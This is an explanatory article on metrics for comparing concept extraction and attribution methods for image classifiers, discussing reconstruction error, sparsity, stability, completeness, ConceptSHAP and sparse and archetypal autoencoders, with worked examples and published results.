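# Metrics for comparing concept extraction methods and attribution techniques in image classifiers

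## What is being compared when two explanations of an image classifier are compared?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as shovel, rabbit or espresso. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the scores fit a large set of labelled photographs, such as ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. Reading the weights does not tell a person why a particular photograph scored high for "shovel". Explanation methods are meant to give the reason in a form that people can understand. The many existing methods often give conflicting explanations of the same image, so researchers have devised metrics to choose between them.

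### One image, and two ways of explaining its score

An image classifier f can be split at any inner layer into two parts. The first part, h, turns an image x into a list of numbers, the activations a = h(x). The second part, g, turns the activations into the output, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). Many studies split the network at the penultimate layer. The final linear map turns that layer's activations into logits, which are the raw class scores before the network converts them into probabilities.

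In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues examine a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that ResNet50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, labels "shovel". The layers up to the penultimate one, h, reduce the photograph to 2,048 non-negative numbers. For each class, the final layer, g, multiplies these numbers by that class's weights and adds the products, and "shovel" gets the largest total. None of the numbers has a name, and most respond to a mixture of visual features.

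An attribution map gives every pixel or region of the image a score meant to show its effect on the output, and is usually drawn as a heatmap. Some methods compute the gradient, which is how fast the class score changes under a tiny change to each pixel. Others cover parts of the image and record how the score changes. For the moon photograph, such a map marks an area but does not show which visual feature in that area raised the "shovel" score. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes this as knowing the "where" without the "what", and reports that in tests with users, maps were enough to expose biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones.

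Concept explanations are meant to supply the "what". For the moon photograph, the CRAFT method returned two leading concepts, which its developers read as "dirt", common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", like those people wear while clearing snow. The method itself returns directions in the space of activations and the image crops that score highest along each direction, so a person has to look at the crops and name what they have in common. The two families of explanation also overlap. CRAFT can draw a separate heatmap for each concept, and *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also maps where each concept appears and how it contributes to the prediction.

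### Concept extraction as one problem with different constraints

A concept vector is a direction in activation space taken to represent one visual concept. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The user collects photographs that show the concept, say stripes, and others that do not. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two groups, and the concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), then measures whether moving the activations along that vector raises a class's score. The drawback is that somebody must think of the concept beforehand and find the photographs.

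Concept extraction looks for a whole set of concept vectors, called a dictionary, in the activations alone, without the labels. ACE, from Ghorbani and colleagues in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), cuts the images of a class into segments, passes each segment through the network and groups the resulting activations into clusters, one per concept. ICE, from Zhang, Madumal and colleagues in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), replaces the clustering with a matrix factorisation that can approximately reconstruct the activations. CRAFT also uses factorisation, but it works on rectangular crops because the filler that ACE puts around its segments can create artefacts. It selects images by the class the model assigned, including misclassified images, because it aims to explain the model rather than the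 human labels.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that all three methods solve the same problem. Stack the activations of n images as the rows of a matrix A. Look for a dictionary V, whose k columns are the concept vectors, and a matrix of coefficients U, whose rows record how much of each concept each image contains. Choose both so as to

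minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖²,

the sum of squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. What separates the methods is the constraint that each puts on U or V, and the constraint largely decides what a "concept" turns out to be.

ACE uses k-means clustering, which requires each row u of U to contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so every item belongs to exactly one concept. Each concept vector is the average of its cluster, so rebuilt activations stay close to those that real images produce. However, an item that shows both dirt and trousers can be assigned to only one of those concepts. ACE reduces this problem by clustering segments instead of whole photographs, though a segment can still show two things.

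Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be at right angles to one another (VᵀV = I). For a given k, no other linear method rebuilds the activations with a smaller squared error. But almost all the coefficients are non-zero, and they may be negative, and it is hard to picture a negative amount of a concept such as a dog's head. The rebuilt activations can also be negative at a layer that never outputs negative numbers, which makes them unlike anything g received in training. And because PCA finds directions in which the images vary, it can miss a concept that every image of the class shares. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of the head in photographs of dogs.

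ICE and CRAFT both use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which forbids negative numbers in U and V. Concepts can then only add to one another, which pushes the solution towards parts such as a blade, an engine or some vegetation. An image typically uses several concepts but not all of them. The vectors need not be at right angles, so two concepts can share some neurons. NMF sits between the other two methods in a fairly exact sense, since adding the right-angle condition to it gives a problem equivalent to k-means. Zhang and colleagues tried several factorisations within ICE, which may be why some later surveys file it under PCA, but they preferred NMF on both computational and human tests.

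A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. The coefficients must be the output of a learned function, u = ψ(a), with at most K of them non-zero. The dictionary can hold many more concepts than the layer has neurons. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) attributes the recent popularity of these networks to how easily they can be trained by gradient descent and applied to new data. NMF, by contrast, requires solving a small optimisation problem to find the coefficients for each new image.

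*FACE* (Bhusal et al., 2025) still builds on the older approach, starting from CRAFT's NMF and importance score.

### Concept importance as attribution on coefficients

A concept can describe the activations well without affecting the prediction. Photographs of St Bernards often contain grass, so an extraction method will probably find a grass concept, but the classifier may not use grass to identify the breed. A second step therefore scores each concept's importance, which is how much it contributes to the model's output.

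Fel, Boutin and colleagues observed that this step is also attribution, applied to concepts instead of pixels. The second half of the network takes the rebuilt activations and outputs the logit of the class in question, so the function being explained is G(u) = g(uVᵀ). Its inputs are k coefficients instead of thousands of pixels, and any attribution method that works on pixels will work on them. The scores explain G, which runs on rebuilt activations, and Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* that its predictions may differ from those of the original f.

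The gradient score measures how fast G changes when one coefficient changes slightly. TCAV keeps only the gradient's sign and reports the share of a class's images for which it is positive. Gradient times Input multiplies the gradient by the coefficient, so an absent concept scores zero. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a starting point, usually all zeros, to the actual coefficients, then multiplies that average by the coefficient's change along the line. Occlusion removes one concept by setting its coefficient to a replacement value (also called the baseline), normally zero, and records the drop in G.

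RISE and Sobol indices both involve repeatedly multiplying all the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1. RISE scores a concept by the average of G over the cases that leave that concept's coefficient unchanged. The Sobol index, in the "total" form that CRAFT uses, is the share of the variation in G that remains, on average, when the random multipliers of all the other concepts stay fixed. It includes both the concept's own effect and its interactions with other concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues chose the Sobol index because gradients in large vision networks are noisy, and get noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output.

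The six can rank the same concepts in opposite orders. An invented example is the logit G(u) = min(1, u₁ + u₂) + 0.2u₃, for an image with all three coefficients equal to 1. Concepts 1 and 2 are redundant, since either alone brings the first term to its maximum of 1. Concept 3 separately adds 0.2.

| Score | Formula for concept i | Concepts 1 and 2 (each) | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂G/∂uᵢ | 0 | 0.2 |
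| Gradient times Input | uᵢ · ∂G/∂uᵢ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | uᵢ · (mean of ∂G/∂uᵢ from 0 to u) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Occlusion | G(u) − G(u with uᵢ = 0) | 0 | 0.2 |
| RISE | mean of G(u ⊙ m), given mᵢ = 1 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Sobol (total) | mean variance of G(u ⊙ m) from mᵢ alone ÷ total variance | 0.57 | 0.06 |

(Here m is the list of random multipliers, and u ⊙ m multiplies the two lists entry by entry.) The gradient, Gradient times Input and Occlusion rank the minor concept first, because neither redundant concept makes any difference while the other is present. Integrated Gradients, RISE and Sobol indices rank it last, because they also evaluate G where both redundant concepts are weak. All six methods are correct about G, but they measure different properties of it, so the question of which concept matters most is incomplete until it specifies a property.

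### What a metric may measure

Metrics differ in the same way. Some measure how well the dictionary describes the activations. Fel, Boutin and colleagues proposed five scores for this stage, including reconstruction error and sparsity, and *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) still reports most of them. One of the five, stability, instead measures repeatability, which is whether the method returns the same concepts from a different sample of images. Repeatability is worth having, but a method that ignored the data and always returned the same vectors would get a perfect stability score.

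Other metrics test whether a method recovers known concepts, which requires images labelled for each concept. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), for instance, pairs each labelled concept with the discovered concept that detects it best, and scores the pair. The score therefore does not measure the other discovered concepts in the dictionary.

Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the model computes. Researchers usually measure it with a removal test, which takes out the parts an explanation marks as important and records how the output changes. Deletion and its reverse, Insertion, are the common versions. Usefulness to people is a separate property, which Fel, Picard and colleagues measured by showing participants some images with the model's predictions and explanations, then asking them to predict the model's output on new images.

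Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction for language models in 2020. According to the summary in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), they hold that an explanation can have either property without the other and that faithfulness comes in degrees. A heatmap that neatly outlines the astronaut would be plausible, but if the same heatmap appeared after someone replaced the network's weights with random numbers, it could hardly explain how the network works. Usefulness differs from both, because a convincing explanation may not help its reader predict what the model will do.

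### Why a real model has no answer key

Comparing explanations would be simpler if there were a ground truth, a correct answer known in advance, to check each one against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a decision process that nobody can observe directly, which leaves evaluators to rely on proxies whose results vary between tasks and models. But in an image classifier, every weight and activation can be inspected, and the difficulty is that there is no unique way to translate them into concepts or regions.

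Reconstruction error alone does not determine a concept dictionary. If UVᵀ reconstructs the activations, then so does (UM)(M⁻¹Vᵀ) for any invertible matrix M, with the same error but different concept vectors. Constraints reduce the choices of M but don't always leave only one, and NMF in general has several solutions. PCA gives a single solution, up to signs and ties, by requiring orthogonal components and ordering them by variance, but there is no particular reason to think that a network's concepts are orthogonal.

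In practice, the ambiguity is large for sparse autoencoders. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, cite findings that the same autoencoder, trained on the same data from different random starting points, can yield very different concepts. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, report that small changes in sparsity or dictionary size can also yield very different concepts while barely changing the reconstruction error. They propose human-labelled concepts as a partial reference, but note that such labels reflect human choices and biases and are not ground truth.

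Human labels cannot settle whether an attribution map is correct either. A person can outline the astronaut in the moon photograph, but the outline records what is in the picture, not what the network responded to. If a map marks the ground instead of the suit, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the classifier relies on the ground because it learned to associate dirt with shovels.

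## How well does a set of concepts describe what the model computes?

A dictionary of concepts can fail to describe a classifier because it reconstructs the activations poorly, or because it reconstructs them well but loses the information that determines the prediction. The five scores that Fel and colleagues proposed in 2023 measure reconstruction, along with the dictionary's sparsity and repeatability. Completeness, an older score, measures how much accuracy the classifier keeps when it receives only the concept scores.

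### Five scores for a dictionary

The activations of image i are aᵢ, and their reconstruction âᵢ is row i of UVᵀ. There are n images and k concepts.

Relative ℓ2 error is the size of the reconstruction error divided by the size of the activations. In its usual form it is

‖A − UVᵀ‖ / ‖A‖,

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Zero means perfect reconstruction, and a dictionary that rebuilt every activation as zero would score 1. The division makes networks with large and small activations comparable.

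Sparsity measures how few concepts represent each image. Fel and colleagues define it in their text as ‖u‖₀/k, the share of an image's coefficients that are not zero. By that definition, k-means would score 1/k, the lowest possible value for an image that contains any concept. But their table gives k-means 0.95 and marks higher values as better, so the published numbers must be the share of coefficients that are zero, 1 − ‖u‖₀/k. A k-means score of 0.95 then implies about 20 concepts per class.

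For stability, they extracted concepts repeatedly from different subsets of 1,000 images. Two runs return their concepts in different orders, so the Hungarian algorithm, a standard way of pairing the items of two lists at the lowest total cost, matches each concept vector from one run with a vector from the other. The cosine of the angle between matched vectors then measures agreement, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Again the table runs opposite to the text, since lower numbers count as better. The published values are presumably distances of the form

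min over pairings π of (1/k) Σᵢ (1 − cos(vᵢ, v′π(i))).

FID normally stands for Fréchet inception distance, a score for generated images that fits a normal distribution to each of two sets of image features and compares the two distributions. Fel and colleagues use the name for the 1-Wasserstein distance between the real and the rebuilt activations. This is the smallest average distance that the points of one set would have to travel to coincide with the points of the other:

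min over pairings σ of (1/n) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − âσ(i)‖.

The OOD score measures whether rebuilt activations are out-of-distribution. It uses Deep-KNN, a detection method based on nearest neighbours, to find how far each rebuilt activation lies from the closest real one. In its simplest form it is

(1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖âᵢ − aⱼ‖.

In these forms, FID and OOD cannot exceed the average reconstruction error, because matching each âᵢ with its own aᵢ is always an option. They can be far smaller: if a method rebuilt every activation perfectly but assigned each one to the wrong image, both would be zero. OOD alone is especially easy to minimize, since a method could score zero by rebuilding every image as the same real activation. Its FID would be poor, which is a good reason to report both.

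### PCA, k-means and NMF compared

Fel and colleagues applied the three methods to the penultimate layers of three standard image classifiers, EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. They used ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each and averaged the scores over the classes. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, so the 16,000 presumably includes crops. The ResNet50 results follow.

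| Score on ResNet50 | Better when | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative ℓ2 error | lower | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Sparsity (share of zeros) | higher | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Stability (distance) | lower | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| FID (1-Wasserstein) | lower | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| OOD | lower | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

PCA's first place on reconstruction was certain before the experiment began. With k concept vectors, all the rebuilt activations lie in a flat space of at most k dimensions. By the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, the space that PCA finds is the best one, and its squared error is

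Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ₖ₎ σⱼ²,

where the σⱼ are the singular values of A, in descending order, which give the strength of each independent direction in the data. NMF and k-means choose from the same k-dimensional reconstructions under extra constraints, so on the data used for fitting they can at best draw level. (The theorem is no help in ranking dictionaries with more concepts than the layer has neurons, as sparse autoencoders often have.) K-means, with its one concept per image, was equally certain to win on sparsity.

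The methods' constraints therefore largely determine these two rankings, but the sizes of the gaps are still informative. On ResNet50, NMF's ban on negative numbers raises its relative error only 0.03 above PCA's, whereas k-means' error is 0.12 higher than PCA's. The errors are large for all three methods. Even PCA, with an error of 0.54, leaves 29% (0.54 squared) of the activations' squared size unexplained. NMF's sparsity is also modest. If k is about 20, a value of 0.44 means that a typical image uses about 11 concepts, which is a lot for a person to read as an explanation.

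The stability result depends less on definitions. If the scores are cosine distances, PCA's 0.38 corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees between matched vectors, compared with 31 degrees for NMF and 23 for k-means. Some of PCA's instability may come from comparing vectors one at a time. When two directions have nearly equal variance, a new sample of images can rotate them within the plane they span, which lowers the cosines but hardly affects the reconstruction. PCA vectors also have arbitrary signs, so a flipped vector has a cosine of −1 with the original unless the signs are aligned first. Still, anyone who wants to name individual vectors needs to get the same ones from each sample.

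Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF is the best compromise and use it for the rest of their work. The reconstruction and stability results support this choice. K-means is more stable than PCA but reconstructs less accurately. On all three networks, NMF closes roughly 70% to 80% of PCA's stability gap to k-means, and its reconstruction is worse than PCA's by at most a quarter of the difference between PCA and k-means.

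FID and OOD scores add little to the case for NMF. NMF has the best FID only on EfficientNetV2, where it scores 0.38 against 0.46 for k-means and 0.47 for PCA. It ties with PCA on MobileNetV2 and does worse than PCA on ResNet50. Its OOD score is better than PCA's on all three models, but it ties with k-means on ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 and is worse than k-means on EfficientNetV2 (1.98 against 1.76). The table has no error bars, so readers cannot tell whether a difference such as 0.17 against 0.21 would hold for ten other classes. NMF is a compromise in that it ranks second of the three methods on reconstruction, sparsity and stability on every model. Whether it is the best compromise depends on how much a user values each property, which the experiment cannot determine.

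The same paper also reports scores for the three methods on the outputs of four successive blocks of ResNet50. The scores generally favour the last block, which the paper presents as support for the common practice of extracting concepts from a deep layer. However, networks tend to group images of the same class together in their last layers, so the activations of a single class may simply be easier to summarise there. FID and OOD are also raw distances, which change with the typical size of a layer's activations, so comparisons between layers or networks need caution. For example, PCA's OOD score is 2.44 on EfficientNetV2 and 0.16 on MobileNetV2, and activation size alone could account for much of the difference.

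### Completeness

None of the five scores depends on the model's output. At the penultimate layer, the logit of a class is a·w + b, where a is the activation, w holds the class's weights and b is a constant. Replacing a with its reconstruction â changes the logit by (â − a)·w. A large reconstruction error at right angles to w therefore doesn't change that logit, but a small error along w can change the prediction.

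*On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. Suppose the activations are m independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 when the number of ones is odd. With m = 20, a dictionary that covers 19 of the flips keeps 95% of the variance but is useless for predicting the output, because the missing flip decides whether the count is odd or even.

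Their completeness score measures this kind of loss. It starts from concept scores, which differ slightly from the coefficients in U. In VGG-16, an older image classifier, the fifth convolutional layer produces a 7 × 7 grid of positions, with 512 numbers at each. At every position, the method multiplies the activations by each concept vector and adds the products, sets values below a threshold to zero, and rescales the resulting list to length 1. Call all these scores together s(x). A recovery function r then tries to turn s(x) back into activations, and the model's own second half, g, turns those into a prediction. Completeness is

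η = (max over r of Acc[g(r(s(x)))] − chance) / (Acc[f(x)] − chance),

where Acc is accuracy on labelled images and chance is the accuracy of random guessing. For a 50-class model with 90% accuracy, concepts that allowed 80% would have a completeness of (0.80 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 0.89. In the coin-flip example, 19 flips have a completeness of 0 and all 20 have a completeness of 1.

In practice r is a small network with 500 hidden units. Yeh and colleagues kept g in place instead of training a new classifier on the scores, partly to save computation and partly to make the measure depend on the parameters of the model being explained.

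But the accuracy in the formula measures agreement with human labels, not with the model's predictions. If a model and its concept-based reconstruction are each right on 90% of images, completeness is 1, yet the two could still disagree on a fifth of the images if their mistakes fall on different ones. Counting matching predictions would measure faithfulness better.

The choice of "chance" matters too. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) works out the main term of completeness for the simplest case, where both the concept c and the model's output are yes or no, coded as +1 and −1. The best achievable accuracy at predicting the output is then

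1/2 + 1/2 Σₗ |E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · P(c(x) = ℓ),

where ℓ takes the values +1 and −1. In words, the best strategy is to look at whether the concept is present and guess whichever output is more common in that case. If the model answers yes for 90% of images, even a concept assigned by coin toss gets 0.9. The subtraction has to remove this, so "chance" should be the accuracy of always guessing yes. With a figure of 0.5 instead, the coin toss would have a completeness of 0.8 for a perfectly accurate model.

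Good reconstruction guarantees good completeness only under narrow conditions. Yeh and colleagues prove that PCA maximises a squared-error version of completeness if g preserves distances, the model fits every label perfectly, the recovery function is linear and the image is treated as a single part. They call these assumptions extremely stringent. Their method instead optimises concept vectors directly for completeness, with extra terms that push each vector towards coherent image patches and away from the other vectors. It achieved the highest completeness on both synthetic images and Animals with Attributes, a dataset of 50 animal classes. This is not surprising, because it was the only method compared that optimised the score.

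### ConceptSHAP: dividing the score among concepts

Completeness belongs to a set of concepts. To give each concept a share, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Add the concepts one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much completeness rises when concept i joins. The average rise is its ConceptSHAP score:

sᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)],

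where the sum covers all sets S that leave out concept i, and m is the number of concepts.

The Shapley value is the only rule for scoring each concept's contribution to completeness that satisfies four conditions. The scores add up to the completeness of the whole set. Two concepts that contribute equally to every set get equal scores, and a concept that never contributes gets zero. If a completeness measure is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

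In the coin-flip model, only the last flip added raises completeness, and each flip is equally likely to be last, so ConceptSHAP gives each of the m flips a score of 1/m. With two flips, each scores 0.5. Two duplicate concepts also score 0.5 each, although either one alone gives a completeness of 1. ConceptSHAP therefore cannot distinguish two concepts that are both required for the prediction from two that can replace each other.

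Computing the score exactly is infeasible for large dictionaries. On Animals with Attributes, Yeh and colleagues started with 70 concepts and had 53 left after removing near-duplicates. That leaves 2⁵³ possible subsets, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, and the definition requires a separate recovery function for each. They therefore estimate the scores by regression on a sample of subsets.

They also calculate a version for each class, using only images with that label. A concept whose nearest image patches show grass was rated important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. They attribute this to all three animals appearing in prairie. As with the St Bernards, the classifier may not use the grass. If rabbits often sit on grass, a recovery function can learn to turn a high grass score into activations that g classifies as a rabbit.

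A concept can add more to completeness than another and still have less effect on the output when somebody changes the input, as Yeh and colleagues found in an experiment with film reviews. Their classifier gave the test reviews an average score of 0.516, where higher means more positive. Adding phrases typical of one negative concept ("wasting my time") lowered the average to 0.103, while phrases typical of a milder negative concept lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with weakly negative reviews that the harsher concept misses.

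### Completeness from the weights alone

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, define completeness without a recovery function or labels. In MCD a concept is a subspace, meaning a flat space that can have many dimensions, instead of a single direction. The method clusters activations from individual image positions and runs PCA within each cluster to find the subspace its members occupy. After the last hidden layer, the model only averages over positions and applies a linear map, so a class's weight vector w splits neatly into a part inside the space that all the concepts span together and a perpendicular remainder w⊥. Completeness is the share of its squared length inside:

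η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|².

Vielhaben and colleagues used this measure to compare how many concepts different methods need to reach η = 0.5 on ten ImageNet classes, for a ResNet50 trained with a newer recipe. The preferred version of MCD, which uses a clustering method designed to find subspaces, needed 4.8 concepts on average. A version with k-means needed 2.7, and PCA needed 146.7. They conclude that one-dimensional concepts give needlessly long explanations.

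Counting dimensions instead of concepts reverses the order. Concepts averaged 44.2 dimensions each for MCD and 74.7 for k-means, so the totals are roughly 212 and 202 directions, against 147 for PCA. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that a single concept could trivially cover everything if it had enough dimensions, so they also report the dimensions, measure the angles between concepts and inspect example images. In those images, the k-means concepts looked broad and hard to tell apart. The comparison supports their preference for MCD only if a 44-dimensional concept is about as easy to understand as a single direction.

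η depends at least as much on the model as on the method. With five MCD concepts for the class "beach wagon", η was 0.89 for a ResNet50 with the original weights and 0.49 for the same architecture with the newer weights. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts covered less of the newer model than three covered of the older one. A low η may therefore mean that the model's evidence is spread over many directions rather than that the extraction went wrong. The formula for η doesn't use images, so missing a direction with large weights lowers η sharply even if the activations hardly vary along that direction. For this reason, an η of 0.5 does not mean that the concepts account for half of the predictions.

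For each image, MCD also guarantees that the contributions of the concepts and of everything outside them add up exactly to the logit, apart from the constant b. This holds for any choice of subspaces, including random ones, so it isn't evidence that the concepts are well chosen. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) keeps both the exact sum and η but finds concepts by segmenting the images first. Its worked example has a completeness of 0.66, so about a third of the squared weight lies outside every concept shown.

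### Can uninformative directions score well?

The fitted version of completeness uses the best recovery function available, so allowing more flexible functions can only raise the best achievable score. Yeh and colleagues used a small network, while *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends a flexible class such as deep networks. Scores obtained with different classes of recovery function are not comparable. A more serious concern is that a flexible enough recovery function could extract the right predictions from meaningless directions.

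*VLG-CBM* (2024) proves a theorem about concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers designed to compute concept scores first and then predict the class from those scores alone. Suppose the k concept directions are random and the layer has d dimensions. The best linear function of the k scores then approximates any linear function of the full activations, with an expected squared error that falls linearly as k grows and reaches zero at k = d. This is because random directions span a random subspace, which on average contains k/d of the squared length of any weight vector.

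ResNet50's last hidden layer has 2,048 dimensions, so 212 random directions would have an η of about 0.10, and 147 would have about 0.07. Both MCD and PCA reached 0.5 with those numbers of directions, so they did find directions that matter for the class.

Fitted completeness is more vulnerable to high scores from random directions, because it measures correct predictions rather than coverage of the weights. If the activations for 50 classes occupied only a 50-dimensional subspace, and we ignore the threshold and rescaling, 50 random directions would determine every activation exactly, and a linear recovery function would reach a completeness of 1. Real activations don't fit a subspace this neatly, but the concern still applies because Yeh and colleagues began with a similar number of concept vectors, 70 for 50 animal classes.

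Removing the completeness term from the training objective lowered the score a lot, which is some evidence that not just any set of vectors would score well. However, the comparison covered ACE, PCA and k-means but no random vectors, which would have given a baseline for the score. That baseline is probably higher on easy tasks. With four concepts, the score reached 0.97 on a two-class film review classifier. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for language models, reports more than 0.9 for every model it tests, also with four concepts and a 500-unit recovery function.

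Continuous concept scores can also carry information beyond the concepts themselves. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested bottleneck models on artificial data whose concepts were designed to give no information about the class. Models that used continuous scores still classified accurately, so the scores must have carried other information. With yes-or-no scores, accuracy fell to near 0.5, which is chance. Completeness also uses continuous scores, and its threshold removes only the small ones.

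*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a metric for this leakage. It orders the concepts by their correlation with the class label, weakest first. It then trains one simple classifier on the true labels of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts, and compares the classifiers' F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy. If the model's scores predict the class better than the true labels do, they must contain extra information. The test needs a true label for every concept, which automatically extracted dictionaries lack. For these, the practical control is to recompute completeness with the same number of random vectors and the same recovery function.

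Even a completeness score far above that control would not show that the individual concepts are right, because completeness has the same ambiguity as reconstruction error. If the concept scores have no threshold, as in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, the recovery function can undo any invertible mixing of the concept vectors in its first step, so the mixing does not change the score. MCD's η is also unchanged, since it depends only on the space the concepts span together.

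## Do these scores still work for dictionaries with thousands of concepts?

The 2023 comparison of PCA, k-means and NMF used a small dictionary for each class, probably of about 20 concepts. Sparse autoencoders usually learn one dictionary of thousands of concepts for all classes. They reconstruct activations better than the older methods, but two training runs can find different concepts. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in vision models, proposed a remedy and added several new scores for large dictionaries.

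### Better reconstruction, less repeatable concepts

Fel and colleagues mainly tested DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without labels. It computes a separate activation for each patch in a grid over the image, which gives about 250 million activations for the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. Autoencoders can process that much data in small batches, but standard algorithms for k-means, PCA and NMF can't easily do so. NMF also needs non-negative activations, and DINOv2's can be negative. The researchers therefore compared the autoencoders with two variants of NMF. Semi-NMF keeps the coefficients non-negative but allows negative numbers in the concept vectors. Convex NMF also makes each concept vector a weighted average of real activations.

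The autoencoders differ in how they set most coefficients to zero. The "vanilla" type penalises the sum of the coefficients, TopK keeps only the K largest for each patch, and JumpReLU removes those below a learned threshold. At equal sparsity, all three reconstructed activations more accurately than the NMF variants.

To test repeatability, Fel and colleagues ran each method four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They paired the concept vectors of two runs as in 2023, but reported average cosine similarity, where higher is better, instead of a distance. TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 scored only about 0.5. The trend was similar when they kept the method but changed 5% or 10% of the data.

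### The archetypal autoencoder

The proposed remedy restricts where concept vectors can lie. An archetypal autoencoder keeps them inside the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of real activations. Since averaging over 250 million activations is impractical, k-means first reduces them to 32,000 cluster centres cⱼ. Each concept vector is then

vᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ cⱼ + λᵢ,

where the weights wᵢⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1. The correction λᵢ lets the vector move a short distance, at most δ, away from the hull. The strict version sets δ to zero and the relaxed version does not. Training adjusts the weights and the correction while the cluster centres stay fixed.

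The results below are for DINOv2 dictionaries of 2,000 concepts with 90% of the coefficients at zero. R² is the percentage of variation in the activations that the reconstruction explains. The "better when" column follows the paper's markings, some of which are questionable.

| Score on DINOv2 | Better when | Vanilla | TopK | Semi-NMF | Convex NMF | Relaxed archetypal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
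| R² (%) | higher | 83.9 | 89.5 | 67.4 | 55.5 | 89.3 |
| Stability (similarity) | higher | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| OOD (distance from data) | lower | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Dead codes | lower | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Stable rank | lower | 86.8 | 141.6 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Effective rank | lower | 363 | 372 | 186 | 289 | 310 |
| Coherence | lower | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
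| Connectivity | higher | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.243 | 0.138 | 0.159 |
| Negative interference | lower | 40.0 | 135.7 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

In the first two rows, the relaxed archetypal autoencoder appears to avoid the trade-off. It reconstructs almost as well as TopK and is as stable as convex NMF, which explains far less of the variation.

Here, the OOD score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between each concept vector and its nearest real activation, averaged over the dictionary. A low score means the concepts point in directions close to those of activations from real patches. The 2023 score of the same name measured reconstructed activations instead of concept vectors.

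The archetypal method has a built-in advantage on the OOD score because its concept vectors start out as cluster centres, which are averages of similar activations. Staying inside the hull would not guarantee a good score by itself, because an equal mixture of 100 activations at right angles to one another has a cosine of only 0.1 with each of them. For the strict version, Fel and colleagues prove that a concept's OOD score is at most 1 minus its largest weight, assuming that the activations in each mixture are at right angles. A concept with 90% of its weight on one activation would therefore score 0.1 or less. Convex NMF, which has a similar constraint, is the only other method with an OOD score below 0.4.

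### What an average similarity of 0.5 means

Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that a stability of 0.5 means half of the concepts return in the second run and the other half are new and at right angles to the old ones. But stability is an average over matched pairs, so it can't distinguish this case from others. TopK's 0.54 could come from half the pairs having a cosine of 1 and the rest 0.08, or from every pair having a cosine of 0.54, an angle of 57 degrees, in which case no concept returned exactly. Intermediate cosines do occur. In one of their examples, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had a cosine of 0.58 with its match in another run, which they count as having no counterpart.

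The highest reported cosine between any two concepts from different runs is above 0.99 for every method, but this only shows that at least one concept was almost the same in two runs.

The lowest realistic score is also above zero, because the matching selects the best partners. Among 2,000 random directions in DINOv2's 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given vector has a cosine of about 0.12 on average. If all the vectors lean towards a common direction, this minimum is higher still.

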